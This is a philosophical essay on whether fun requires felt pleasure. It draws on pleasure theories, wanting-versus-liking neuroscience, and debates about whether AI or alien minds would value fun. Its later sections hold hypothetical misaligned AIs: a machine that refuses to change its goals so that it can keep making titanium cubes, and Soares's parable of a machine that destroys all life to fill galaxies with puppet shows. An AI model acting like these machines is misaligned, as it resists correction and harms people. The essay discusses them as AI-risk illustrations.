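Vera's evening playing a game meets every condition of challenge, novelty and choice that a structural specification of fun is likely to include, but she doesn't enjoy any of it. She isn't pleased when she wins or disappointed when she loses, and she gets no satisfaction from a clever move. Her friend Tom plays the same game in the same way and loves it.

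Most English speakers would say that Tom is having fun and Vera isn't. If they are right, and if Vera could exist, a structural specification leaves out something essential. But Vera may be impossible, because playing in that way may simply be enjoying oneself. In that case, the specification doesn't need to mention pleasure, because the play it describes is already pleasure.

Aydede (2017), in *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure*, asks what kind of difference there is between a taste he enjoys and one that leaves him indifferent. We can ask the same about Tom and Vera. The answer depends on what pleasure is, which philosophers disagree about.

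### What Tom has and Vera lacks

The simplest answer is that Tom has a feeling that Vera lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), many philosophers have taken pleasure to be a single feature of experience, which makes an experience good and attractive to the extent that it is present. John Locke thought we could learn what pleasure is only by feeling it. The same sweet taste can delight you when you are hungry and not when you are full, so pleasure isn't a sensation like sweetness. If pleasure is a felt quality, Vera is possible, because we could describe her moves, her attention and everything she learned without saying how the evening felt.

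People disagree about what the feeling of pleasure is. Sidgwick looked for a constant quality in his own pleasures and found none. The encyclopedia quotes a saying among Afghan men that the four chief pleasures are a hot bath, a youth with his friends, a man with a woman, and seeing one's son grown up. It is hard to say what these have in common with each other, let alone with the thrill of a horror film. Fred Feldman concludes in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* that "there simply is no such feeling" as pleasure itself. He adds that hedonists who think only this feeling is good must conclude that nothing good has ever happened.

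Feldman may be too confident, because people are poor observers of their own feelings. According to the encyclopedia, demanding tasks reduce brain activity that may keep track of how we feel, and some ways of examining a feeling may do the same. Sidgwick could therefore have missed something. We can't rely on Vera's own report either. If she says after a hard match that she felt nothing, she may have enjoyed herself without noticing, and she is a real counterexample only if she felt no pleasure at all.

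Feldman himself thinks Tom has an attitude that Vera lacks. He thinks that pleasure, like belief, is always about something, and that feeling is not essential to it. Tom takes pleasure in the fact that he is playing, whereas Vera only knows that she is. Vera is still possible on this view, and a complete specification of fun would have to include the attitude, which is pleasure.

The encyclopedia raises several doubts about Feldman's theory. A puppy or a nursing baby seems to feel pleasure but may not be able to have attitudes to facts. Someone can also wake up in a good mood that isn't about anything. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe noticed that a person can enjoy riding with someone without enjoying the thought that she is riding with them, and vice versa, even though both involve the same fact. It seems more natural to say that she enjoys two activities, riding and thinking, which is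 closer to the view that pleasure is a way of doing something.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, explains pleasure through desire, calling it "the subjective satisfaction of desire". For Tom, this means roughly that he wants the experience he is having and believes he is having it. Vera is harder to describe on this view. She chose the game, refuses shortcuts and comes back every week. If she does all this because she wants the experience of playing for its own sake, then she is enjoying herself, even if she says she isn't. To describe her as joyless, we have to add that she plays without wanting the experience for its own sake.

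But people can want an experience, get it and still not enjoy it. A man may badly want to keep scratching an itch without getting any pleasure from it, and an addict may satisfy a craving without pleasure too. Heathwood could count only desires of the right kind, but according to the encyclopedia, there is probably no way to pick those out without mentioning pleasure. It also suggests that desire theories rely on an ambiguity in the word "satisfied". A desire is satisfied when what you wanted happens, even if you never find out, whereas feeling satisfied is an experience.

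Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who wrote about pleasure in the 1940s and 1950s, would have said that Vera was mistaken. He held that enjoying an activity is doing it wholeheartedly, without distraction from other activities or from feelings of any kind, and not having a feeling that accompanies it. On this view, if Vera is as absorbed as Tom, she is enjoying the game as much as he is. Describing her engagement would already describe her pleasure, so a structural specification could leave out the word "pleasure" without losing any content.

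Ryle argued that if pleasure were a feeling, it would draw our attention away from the music we were enjoying and towards itself. The encyclopedia replies that pleasure usually directs attention to whatever we are enjoying. Tang, in *Is Pleasure Sensation?*, thinks the long argument over sensations has missed the main task in understanding pleasure, and finds more promise in what Ryle took from Aristotle about the pleasure of intelligent activities. That part of Ryle's view fits games well, but absorption isn't always enjoyable. A mother searching a crowded beach for her lost son is wholehearted and undistracted, but she is miserable. Ryle could answer that she would rather not have to search. He would then have to say that people enjoy only what they want to do for its own sake, and the man scratching his itch would be a problem for him too.

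Aristotle described pleasure as an "activity of the natural state" that is "unimpeded" (as translated in Price (2017), *Two Lectures on Varieties of Pleasure in Plato and Aristotle*). Elsewhere he said that pleasure completes an activity, like the bloom that comes with youth. He thought each activity had its own pleasure, which strengthened it against competing ones. Tom's pleasure in the game would therefore help him concentrate on it. On this view, if Vera feels nothing, something is probably wrong with her or with the game. For example, she may be exhausted. A specification that required the agent and the activity to be in good order would imply pleasure without mentioning it.

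John Stuart Mill objected to tying pleasure to good functioning, and the encyclopedia expands his objection with an example. A keen nose gives you a more precise experience of a bad smell, but not a more pleasant one. An Aristotelian could reply that a stench isn't a suitable thing to smell, but if "suitable" means that people enjoy smelling it, the explanation is circular. Defining fun as "the right amount" of challenge and novelty risks the same problem, because if the right amount is the amount people enjoy, the definition still depends on pleasure.

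| What pleasure is | Could Vera exist? | Would a full description of her engagement already describe pleasure? |
|---|---|---|
| A felt quality | Yes | No |
| An attitude of taking pleasure in something (Feldman) | Yes | No |
| Getting an experience one wants (Heathwood) | Only if she doesn't want the experience for itself | Yes, if she wants it for itself |
| Wholehearted absorption (Ryle) | No | Yes |
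| Unimpeded activity, or what completes it (Aristotle) | Not if everything is in good order | Yes, if we can define "good order" without circularity |

### Wanting without liking

Ryle and Heathwood both connect enjoying an activity with being drawn to it. Experiments on animals and people suggest that this connection can break.

In the 1980s, most scientists who studied reward believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson did too, but they changed their minds after experiments that measured how much rats liked a taste separately from how hard they would work for it.

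To measure liking, researchers put a taste directly into the animal's mouth and watch its face. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes a recent version, in which rats received one millilitre of weak sugar solution over a minute while a camera filmed them from below using a mirror. Rhythmic tongue movements, sideways tongue movements and paw licking indicate liking, while gaping and head shaking indicate disgust. Human babies make similar faces, licking their lips at sweet tastes and gaping at bitter ones. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that this method has the advantage of not requiring the rat to approach or choose the food. Researchers use those behaviours to measure wanting, for example by recording whether the rat goes to the food, eats it or presses a lever to get it.

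Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine drives the pursuit of rewards but doesn't produce the pleasure of them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions important for reward. These rats never chose to eat, drink or pursue any other reward, but they still made the normal facial expressions of liking when sugar was put in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and a drug that worked without dopamine could make them like another sweet taste more. When experimenters stimulated dopamine systems instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but didn't seem to like it any better.

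People show some of the same patterns. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they had become apathetic about such things. Cocaine users showed the opposite in another experiment, where they could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

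Some of the evidence about dopamine counts against Robinson and Berridge. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that rats on dopamine-blocking drugs lick in shorter bursts, as they do when a sugar solution is weaker, which suggests that they like it less. Berridge replies that licking at a spout is voluntary, so it depends on wanting as well as liking. That reply doesn't explain the findings on music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri (2019) reports an experiment in which people took a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it and a placebo in separate sessions. Compared with the placebo, the first drug increased their pleasure in music and the second reduced it. Listening to music is more like playing a board game than tasting sugar is, so dopamine may matter to some of the pleasures that are most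 important for fun. Wanting and liking can still be separate processes, though, even if they share some of their chemistry.

These findings help explain how Vera could keep playing without enjoying it, but none of them describes a case like hers. Pressing a button isn't much like playing a board game. A compulsive gambler is closer, since he faces real uncertainty and may be absorbed for hours. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* notes that wanting of this sort need not be pleasant. But unlike Vera, who can stop whenever she likes, the gambler finds it hard to stop. Perhaps only compulsion keeps people playing a game they don't enjoy, though these experiments don't show that.

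It is also unclear what would count as having no pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, thinks liking can be unconscious. In one experiment, thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change, but they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it than people who had seen neutral faces. People who had seen angry faces did the reverse. *Pleasure and Desire* goes further and treats pleasure as the mind's way of representing that something is good for the animal, which can happen without any feeling, as when the gut sends signals about sugar and fat to the brain. Vera might have plenty of pleasure in that sense. But if she can't feel it, it isn't what Tom is glad to have, and it wouldn't persuade anyone that she was having fun.

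I think it more likely than not that somebody could play as Vera does and feel no pleasure. The experiments count against treating pleasure as a form of pursuit, and infants and people in unexplained good moods seem to feel pleasure without any absorbing activity. So fun, in the everyday sense, requires some pleasure, and a specification that omits pleasure will wrongly count Vera as having fun.

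### Not for the sake of pleasure alone

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a contributor to LessWrong, drew a different conclusion from this research. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, he responds to people who told him that everyone acts only for pleasure, or that we could make a superintelligent machine safe by programming it to maximise pleasure. He begins with a harsher version of the experience machine. Scientists offer to give you pleasure more intense than an orgasm for an abnormally long life, then launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can interfere. Most people refuse. Since such intuitions can mislead us about what we want, he adds the evidence that wanting and liking are separate.

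Muehlhauser's most striking example comes from Berridge, who describes rats that learned to associate a lever with water as salty as the Dead Sea and came to find the lever repulsive. When the rats were short of salt for the first time in their lives, the lever immediately attracted them. They wanted the salt before it had ever tasted good to them. Muehlhauser concludes that we want more than pleasure, so a machine that provided only pleasure would not give us everything we want.

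One of Muehlhauser's readers replied that once the rat has tasted the salt, it will want it for the pleasure, and that the brain of an addict who craves a drug he no longer likes is "being fooled". Another wondered who was making the argument Muehlhauser had attacked, that people want only pleasure and so a machine should maximise it. A hedonist can accept all the neuroscience and still say that pleasure is the only thing *worth* wanting.

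I think both readers were right. The experiments show that pleasure isn't our only motivation, but not that whatever motivates us is good. If they did, the cocaine users' button-pressing would be evidence that the tiny dose was good for them. The experiments are also a problem for defining fun through pursuit, because how long people play, how hard they try and whether they come back are mostly measures of wanting.

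### Spotting fun and making it

People usually recognise fun by signs such as laughter. The encyclopedia quotes Charles Darwin's story of a child under four who, when asked what "good spirits" meant, answered, "It is laughing, talking, and kissing." The child didn't need a theory of pleasure to say this, but laughter is a good sign of fun because it expresses enjoyment, so an observer who relies on it is tracking pleasure indirectly.

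A games company could try to do without such signs. Suppose it scores sessions only on how well the game matches the players' skill, how often it presents something new and how freely people can leave, and that players enjoy 900 of every 1,000 sessions that score well. The company could then use the scores to choose games without asking anyone. But somebody must at some point have found out which sessions people enjoyed, or the company wouldn't have known which features to score or how often the scores were right.

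The figure of 900 in 1,000 also holds only for the kinds of players and games the company has already tried. A planner trying to maximize the number of high-scoring sessions could fill the world with players like Vera, and every session would pass. Similarly, a slot machine might score highest if the company scored games by how often people returned.

Tracking pleasure isn't enough to produce fun. Berridge describes "hedonic hotspots", patches of a rat's brain about a cubic millimetre in size, where injecting certain opioids can double or triple the rat's facial expressions of liking. Doing the same in people might make a sip of sugar water wonderful without anyone playing, laughing or being surprised. Measuring the pleasure could also spoil it, since Berridge cites evidence that paying attention to a pleasant feeling can make it fade.

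In everyday life, people can produce fun without tracking pleasure closely, because they know roughly what their friends enjoy. An agent without this knowledge could use someone else's list of the features of fun activities, but it could not tell when the list had stopped working.

### "Because it was fun"

If Tom says he enjoyed Thursday evening because it was fun, he has given a reason only if "fun" means more than that he enjoyed it. Do we enjoy things because they are fun, or do we call them fun because we enjoy them?

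The encyclopedia raises a similar question about pleasure. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can likewise ask whether animals pursue pleasure because it is good, or whether it is good because they pursue it. If pleasure's goodness has nothing to do with pursuit, it seems a remarkable coincidence that animals pursue pleasure and not pain. Some hedonists answer that animals recognise that pleasure is good. The encyclopedia expresses the hope that science may settle the matter or suggest a third possibility.

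Tom's case is easier because he can say more about why he enjoyed the evening. The match was close, one friend tried a strategy he had never seen, and another friend's bluff failed at the worst possible moment. His enjoyment helps to justify calling the evening fun, since Vera was at the same table and it wasn't fun for her.

The features and the pleasure also have to be connected. Suppose Tom had taken one of Greg Stock's pills before the match, and all his pleasure came from the pill. He would have been happy while playing, but he wouldn't have been enjoying the game. People can be wrong about where their pleasure comes from. The encyclopedia explains results like the one with the happy faces by saying that the mind credits a drink with pleasantness that came from elsewhere. Tom could likewise credit the game with pleasure that came from the wine.

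Egan's Peer is a harder case, because he does get his pleasure from carving table legs, but only because he altered himself to love it. Whether he is having fun depends on how much the activity itself has to contribute to his pleasure, and the ordinary use of the word "fun" probably doesn't settle that.

An explanation of why fun is good would be incomplete if it left out pleasure. Players learn things, exercise their abilities and keep up friendships, which are all real goods, but Vera's Thursdays have them too. If a mother could choose either Vera's life or Tom's for her child, with every move and every conversation the same, she would surely choose Tom's, and the only reason she could give is that he enjoys it. Pleasure need not be the whole explanation, though, since she might also prefer Tom's life to a lifetime of equally pleasant pills.

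Aristotle would say this is the wrong way to divide fun's value. He thought the worth of a pleasure depended on the worth of its activity, so better activities bring better pleasures. We could then explain why fun is good by explaining why playing well is good, and pleasure would come with it. This would be the best hope for an explanation that doesn't start with pleasure. But according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone has explained the value of pleasure by some more basic value in how living things function, and the example of the keen nose suggests why that would be difficult.

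Anscombe had another reason for not starting with pleasure. She thought that "because it was pleasant" makes sense of an action only if we already understand the ways in which something can be good, and that no momentary feeling could give us that understanding. This may be true of some pleasures, such as pride in a promotion, but it is much less convincing for the pleasure of smelling a flower, which gives someone a reason to linger even if she has no larger picture of the good life.

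If Heathwood is right about pleasure, an account of fun that deliberately avoids mentioning pleasure may still rely on it. Someone might explain why fun is good by saying only that Tom got an experience he wanted for its own sake. Heathwood would answer that this *is* pleasure, and he argues that the most plausible form of hedonism and the most plausible desire theory are the same theory. In *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a hedonist reply to Yudkowsky, Cooijmans (2014) similarly wonders whether he and people who want to satisfy preferences are only representing the same thing differently. The gambler and the cocaine users are a reason to think the disagreement goes beyond representation.

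### Wanting the feeling for itself

A LessWrong contributor complained that Yudkowsky tends not to acknowledge that people can care about their inner experiences for their own sake. According to this contributor, he often writes as if people must value video games or science and can't value the pleasure they get from them. The contributor said that, given a well-behaved superintelligent machine, they would ask it to stop them from feeling bored rather than to rearrange the universe so that a human brain never ran out of novelty.

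Later the same person wrote that they couldn't enjoy life without being useful, having some influence on the world and competing with others, and that a future without these things distressed them deeply. Another reader compared the old remarks with the new ones and asked whether the contributor still believed the old ones. The contributor may have changed their mind, but the remarks are also compatible, because someone can want to feel wonderful and want the feeling to come from a life in which they matter to other people.

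The complaint is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, who says he values both a discovery and somebody's enjoyment of it. He objects to making pleasure the measure of everything else. We can include pleasure in fun without making it the measure. Suppose we rate enjoyment from 0 to 10 and count an evening as fun only if people were playing and their enjoyment was at least 4. Among evenings that qualify, we prefer those with more challenge, better company and more freedom. Tom's close match, which he rates at 6, can rank above an easy win he rates at 8. Vera's match doesn't qualify because she rates it at 0, and an evening spent on Stock's pill doesn't qualify even at 10, because nobody played.

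A designer who used this rule would still have to say what pleasure is, but she would mainly need to tell enjoyable evenings from joyless ones, which is easier than measuring how enjoyable each one was. A hedonist will object that the cut-off is arbitrary, because raising enjoyment from 3 to 4 would matter and raising it from 4 to 10 would not. The designer could also give weight to enjoyment above the cut-off, but she would then have to decide how much of it made up for a duller game or worse company.

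*What does pleasure want?* (Tooming, 2022) describes "dynamic pleasure", which moves people to explore other options rather than prolong the experience they are having. A reader who can't wait to turn the page, for example, is enjoying the book but doesn't want to stay on the same page. This is a reason to doubt that an agent told to care about pleasure would necessarily find the most pleasant moment available and hold on to it. Much of the pleasure of games seems to be dynamic, and a specification of fun could require this kind of pleasure in particular.

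None of this gives the contributor everything they wanted. Under the rule, pleasure counts only when it comes with play, so a long hot bath would count for nothing. Someone who values inner experience for its own sake will want the bath to count too. Pleasure can be both part of the description of narrow fun and a separate item among the things that make a life worth living, so nobody needs to broaden the definition of "fun" to include the bath.

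## Would other kinds of mind have fun or value it?

Vera, who plays a board game every Thursday without enjoying it, would be an unusual human, but minds like hers might be common elsewhere. An alien or a machine might learn, explore and overcome obstacles without enjoying any of it, or might delight in things that would bore any human.

We can ask three things about such a mind:

- Could it have fun?
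- Would it value fun for its own sake?
- Would its fun be good by our standards?

Whether a mind has fun, whether it values fun, and whether we would approve of its fun are separate questions. A dog can have fun without caring whether there is any in the future. A machine that felt nothing could have the terminal goal of keeping playgrounds open. A species of intelligent predators could have fun and value it above everything else, but get all of it from tormenting their prey.

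### Which minds can have fun?

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, ask which activities different kinds of mind could perform without getting bored. They treat a mind as an algorithm, which a string of digits can represent, and they represent pieces of information in the same way. They then define a function that takes one mind and one piece of information and returns "true" or "false". It returns "true" if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and at least one of these conditions also holds:

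- Novelty fun: the mind has never turned this information into knowledge before.
- Process fun: the mind finds the process of doing so fun, whether or not the information is new.

| | New information | Information the person already had |
|---|---|---|
| New process | Watching a 3D film for the first time | Euler finding a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, long after Euclid |
| Routine process | A biologist finding a new species of beetle by her usual method | Washing the dishes |

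The function needs both inputs because a beetle that delights a biologist may bore her brother. But the definition of process fun is circular, since it contains the word "fun", and the condition for novelty fun is too broad. A woman who reads the timetable of a bus she will never take is turning new information into knowledge, so the function returns "true". Ziesche and Yampolskiy themselves point out that many new things are boring. The obvious fix is to require that she enjoy it.

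The same fault affects what the function implies about other minds. Ziesche and Yampolskiy imagine a mind that never has fun and another that has fun whatever it does. They also ask whether a machine devoted to making paperclips has fun when it finds a faster way to make them, but leave the answer open. Yet their function would return "true" for this machine and for any other mind that learned something new. They are right to leave the question open, so the function has to change.

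Ziesche and Yampolskiy argue that some non-human minds must be able to have fun because there are infinitely many possible minds. This doesn't follow, just as having infinitely many even numbers doesn't mean that some of them are odd. A better reason is that human minds already differ from one another, and it would be strange if one more small difference, such as an extra colour receptor in the eye, made fun impossible. Some animals also seem to have fun. Other minds might even have kinds of fun that we can't. Ziesche and Yampolskiy borrow an example from R. P. W. Loosemore, in which someone moves into a body that can swim through Jupiter's atmosphere.

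Minds much less like ours are harder to judge. If fun requires felt pleasure, we need to know whether they feel anything, and their abilities are a poor guide to that. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players without being happy or sad. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that pain began as a reflex for pulling away from damage, before evolution turned it into a general signal not to do something again. On this view, we have pleasure and pain because of how our brains happened to evolve, and other designs could perform the same functions without them.

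Stockfish shows only that a machine can do one difficult thing without feelings. In *Losing the Future*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligent machine wouldn't need consciousness either, but they say that nobody understands the question well enough to be confident. They rely partly on the precedent of enthusiasts in the 2000s who wrongly insisted that the only realistic way to build an artificial intelligence was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. That precedent is a good reason not to assume that every capable mind works like ours, but it doesn't show which parts of our minds a capable mind could do without.

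### An agent that never gets bored

Even a mind that could have fun might not value it. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argues that the need to learn about the world would not give every intelligent agent a taste for novelty. He accepts that every agent faces a choice between exploiting the best method it knows and exploring to find a better one, but he denies that it needs to get bored to choose well.

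For example, a machine might make 100 paperclips a day and want nothing else. It can give up a day's production to run an experiment with a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to make ten more paperclips every day. With 1,000 days left, it would lose 100 paperclips and gain 0.1 × 10 × 999 = 999 on average, so it runs the experiment. With 50 days left, it would gain only 0.1 × 10 × 49 = 49 on average, so it keeps making paperclips.

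The machine will also stop exploring once it has found the easy improvements, and will repeat its best method until its time runs out. Even with 1,000 days left, an experiment with a 1 per cent chance of adding one paperclip a day would gain about 10 paperclips on average, but running it would mean losing at least 100. The machine won't mind the repetition, because its only goal is to make paperclips.

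Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they get older because they have less time left to use anything they discover. If so, they are making the same calculation as the machine with 50 days left. But he thinks people also want novelty when they have nothing to gain from it. Even if one restaurant's lasagne were the best meal they would ever eat, and a drug kept it tasting as good as it did the first time, many people would still want a different dinner now and then, knowing it would taste slightly worse.

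Yudkowsky and Soares give a larger example of a superintelligent machine that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't work out the best recipe in advance. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake, without eating the same kind twice. Once further improvements were negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind forever. It would know that a human would be bored, but would have no reason to care.

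An agent can explore on an enormous scale without valuing exploration as an end. A machine looking only for the best recipe might try new foods for a million years, and an observer during that time couldn't tell from what it ate whether it valued variety for its own sake.

Whether an efficient agent ends up repeating itself depends on its goal and its surroundings. An agent that wanted to prove as many different theorems as possible could never settle into repetition, because proving the same theorem again wouldn't count. An agent with clever rivals might also have to keep exploring, because they would learn to counter its best method. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't cover every efficient agent, but it does show that an agent can be perfectly rational without any taste for novelty, which is all he needs to show.

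### A pill for loving car doors

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a mind without curiosity wouldn't have to acquire it to learn from the discoveries it brings. Curiosity leads people to discoveries that no calculation would have recommended, as when someone digs up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and finds treasure. A mind that never felt curious could still notice from such cases that odd things sometimes turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw, and set aside some time for them. It would always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but would dig up odd patches of ground only when digging took little effort.

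A mind that estimated the value of information directly might explore better than we do. People were satisfied for a long time with the idea that Thor threw lightning bolts, and the mathematics that explains lightning properly bores many students. Such a mind would have no preference for the story about Thor, and puzzle games wouldn't distract it.

A mind that already explores well without enjoying it has no practical reason to start enjoying it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare curiosity to a pill that would make you feel delighted whenever you opened a car door. You open car doors to go somewhere, and the pill wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries. It might even distract you from the trip, because you could spend the afternoon opening and closing the door.

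A mind that doesn't care about happiness may have no reason to take up curiosity, even if doing so would make it happier. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It predicts that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back. But it also predicts that there would be fewer cubes, so it stays as it is. Most people would likewise refuse a pill that made them care only about cubes, even if they knew they would be grateful afterwards. A machine that did care about feeling good could make itself feel good all the time, without tying the feeling to discovery.

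A machine that starts out curious might later replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. If it judges changes to itself by the goals it already has, it would do this willingly only if it regarded curiosity as a tool. A machine that valued discovery for its own sake would see the replacement as a loss, so it would have some reason to keep its curiosity. By the same reasoning, a mind that starts without a love of discovery has little reason to acquire one.

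Minds may start with quite different values. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, might acquire some useful strategies as terminal values, much as humans did through evolution. But they doubt the result would closely resemble human curiosity.

### Do many minds need to play?

The researcher Beren Millidge thinks that drives like ours may be less peculiar to humans than Yudkowsky supposes. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he considers a future in which many artificial minds compete and none dominates. He says human values evolved through competition, for reasons we can understand, though people often treat them as arbitrary. In his account, affection and friendship evolved because they help animals cooperate, and anger because it punishes cheats. He describes play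 and curiosity as "very simple exploration drives". Any creature that learns by trial and error has to try new things, and these drives push it to do so.

Millidge points out that many other mammals have similar drives. But mammals inherited much of their brains from a common ancestor, so their playfulness may have evolved only once. Play in octopuses would be stronger evidence that other kinds of mind would have fun, since their large brains evolved separately from ours.

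Millidge thinks human-like values require certain conditions. Most are conditions for cooperation, such as roughly equal power and a memory for who cheated, but the one that matters most for play is limited computing power. He regards values as rules of thumb that save agents from working out the best action every time. A mind powerful enough to do the full calculation, he says, might have nothing that a moral philosopher would recognise as a value. A mind that could always calculate when to explore might likewise have no use for curiosity.

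In a comment on the talk, one reader objected that Millidge had confused the distinction between terminal and instrumental values with the distinction between habit and fresh reasoning. An agent that does something because it is useful can work out that it is useful each time, or can do it out of habit. People have thousands of useful habits and drop them easily. The commenter learned as a child to ask his parents for lifts, and stopped when this no longer worked. Someone who has walked the same way for decades will walk differently as soon as they put on high heels.

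On this view, an ally who cooperates out of habit will betray you a little later than one who keeps recalculating whether to cooperate, but neither is really your friend. The commenter similarly argues that a machine with enough strategic skill could work out when to explore or play, and do so without caring about curiosity or play.

The objection is right about habits, but the commenter also accepts that evolution gave people drives they value for their own sake. Both sides therefore agree that competition can produce a creature that loves to play, but disagree about whether competition between artificial minds would do so again. If some of those minds loved exploring and others calculated exactly when it was useful, those that loved it would keep exploring after it had stopped being useful and would fall behind. Competition could therefore remove a love of play as well as create one. Millidge's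 account works best for minds that, like ours, can't calculate exactly when exploring is useful.

Even if such minds evolved drives to explore, those drives might not resemble our fun. Another commenter suggested that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts were as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

### Boring by whose standard?

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who enjoy playing the same level of a video game forever, as long as the pixels are a slightly different shade each time. *In Praise of Boredom* describes their civilisation as "human::boring". The prefix, borrowed from programming, shows which definition of a word applies, so the term means "boring by the human standard". It doesn't imply that the aliens are bored or mistaken.

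Aliens with a stricter sense of repetition than ours might look at one day in one person's life and not bother with the rest of humanity. To us, they would seem to give up every game before they got good at it. Yudkowsky thinks that two civilisations with similar standards could enjoy visiting each other, because each would find the other's art new but not chaotic.

He had explained the logic behind the prefix in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008). An artist named Fred draws magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Fred thinks the monster is bound to prefer her to its own kind, because anyone can see that soft skin is more attractive than slimy scales. He treats attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking. In Yudkowsky's notation, it is a function of two things, an admirer and an entity. We can write fun in the same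 way:

Fun: Mind, Activity → [0, ∞)

The function takes a mind and an activity and returns a number that is zero or greater. If we fix the mind, we get a function of the activity alone, such as human::fun. According to a summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted on LessWrong, both ways of talking about fun are legitimate, and problems arise only when we confuse them.

This leaves a choice about what "fun" means when we say that a future should be full of it. We could mean whatever each mind's own standard picks out. Then the alien who loves the slightly different pixels is having fun, just as he says, and we don't contradict him when we call the game boring. This fits everyday usage well, since people say that golf is fun for some and not for others. But it makes a poor target for an agent that wants as much fun as possible, because the easiest way to produce fun would be to build minds that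 find everything fun, even washing dishes.

Alternatively, by "fun" we could mean whatever our standard picks out, whoever is involved. Then the alien's game isn't fun, however much he loves it. This prevents anyone from reaching the target by building minds that are easy to please. But it shouldn't trouble the alien that human::fun is better than alien::fun by the human standard, because he can say with equal justification that alien::fun is better by the alien standard.

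It is also unclear who "we" are. Other people enjoy bowling, so it may be boring only by Yudkowsky's own standard, or "Eliezer::boring", as one of his readers put it. If each person has a separate standard, human::fun is at best a rough summary of several billion of them. People also revise their standards. In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky suggests looking beyond what humans value now to what they would predictably come to value if they knew more and thought for longer. This might bring people's standards closer together, but nobody knows how close.

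A third possibility is a standard that every sufficiently thoughtful mind would accept. Very different civilisations might well agree to keep their beliefs accurate, honour their bargains, avoid causing terrible suffering and be careful about anything irreversible. Each of these rules protects other minds or makes them easier to deal with. A rule that life should be fun does neither, because civilisations seldom need their trading partners to enjoy themselves. All the civilisations in a galaxy could follow the shared rules and still have no fun.

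A mind could revise its own highest goals without having fun or valuing it. Someone might argue otherwise, on the grounds that a truly autonomous mind must be able to revise these goals. Because it can't know in advance what the best new goals would be, it has to try things out, as artists do, without a fixed measure of success. That is something like play, but a mind could search this way without enjoying it, and could stop when it was satisfied with what it had found. So this argument has the same weakness as the argument that every rational agent must love exploration.

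### Someone to enjoy it

Soares and Yudkowsky combine the two standards in a different way. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they call their outlook cosmopolitan and say they care about other minds, including minds that run on computer chips and want nothing that humans want. They would hate to see the future permanently tied to the values of people in the twenty-first century.

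A father who can't stand football may still buy his daughter a ball because she loves the game. The wish for her to have fun is his, but what counts as fun for her depends on her tastes. A cosmopolitan can take the same attitude to aliens, judging by human standards that it is good for other minds to enjoy themselves while accepting that what they enjoy depends on their own standards.

The aliens may not care about our aims in return. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that most possible minds wouldn't care about variety or about anyone else's aims. They describe a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", in which people who want a diverse universe must not hand it over to a mind that would make it uniform.

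Some people worry less about humans being replaced. Soares and Yudkowsky quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. They also cite a report that Larry Page, a founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Soares and Yudkowsky agree that a mind doesn't have to be human to matter, but they don't want the people alive now to be killed, and they doubt that whatever replaced us would enjoy anything.

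Soares illustrates the doubt with a parable from 2023. An engineer says it is good news that an artificial intelligence won't have simple goals, because he values complexity. The machine then destroys all life within reach and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which rough imitations of people perform strange dances and no two puppets ever say the same thing. But nobody is watching, because the machine never had feelings and long ago took itself apart to make more shows.

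The shows have plenty of variety, and they satisfy complicated drives that the machine picked up in training, but nobody enjoys performing or watching them. This explains why Soares gives consciousness such an important place. If alien fun matters to us because it is good for the aliens, there must be aliens it is good for. One reader of Millidge's talk made a similar point about corporations. Their reputations and agreements are useful to the people who deal with them, but the reader thought that a world with only corporations in it would be dead.

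A desire theorist might disagree, since the puppet-maker got exactly what it wanted. Soares doesn't refute this view, and the parable mainly makes it hard to believe. Most desire theorists probably have conscious beings in mind, and would hesitate to say that a thermostat is better off in a room at the right temperature. But they would then have to explain why consciousness matters if feelings don't.

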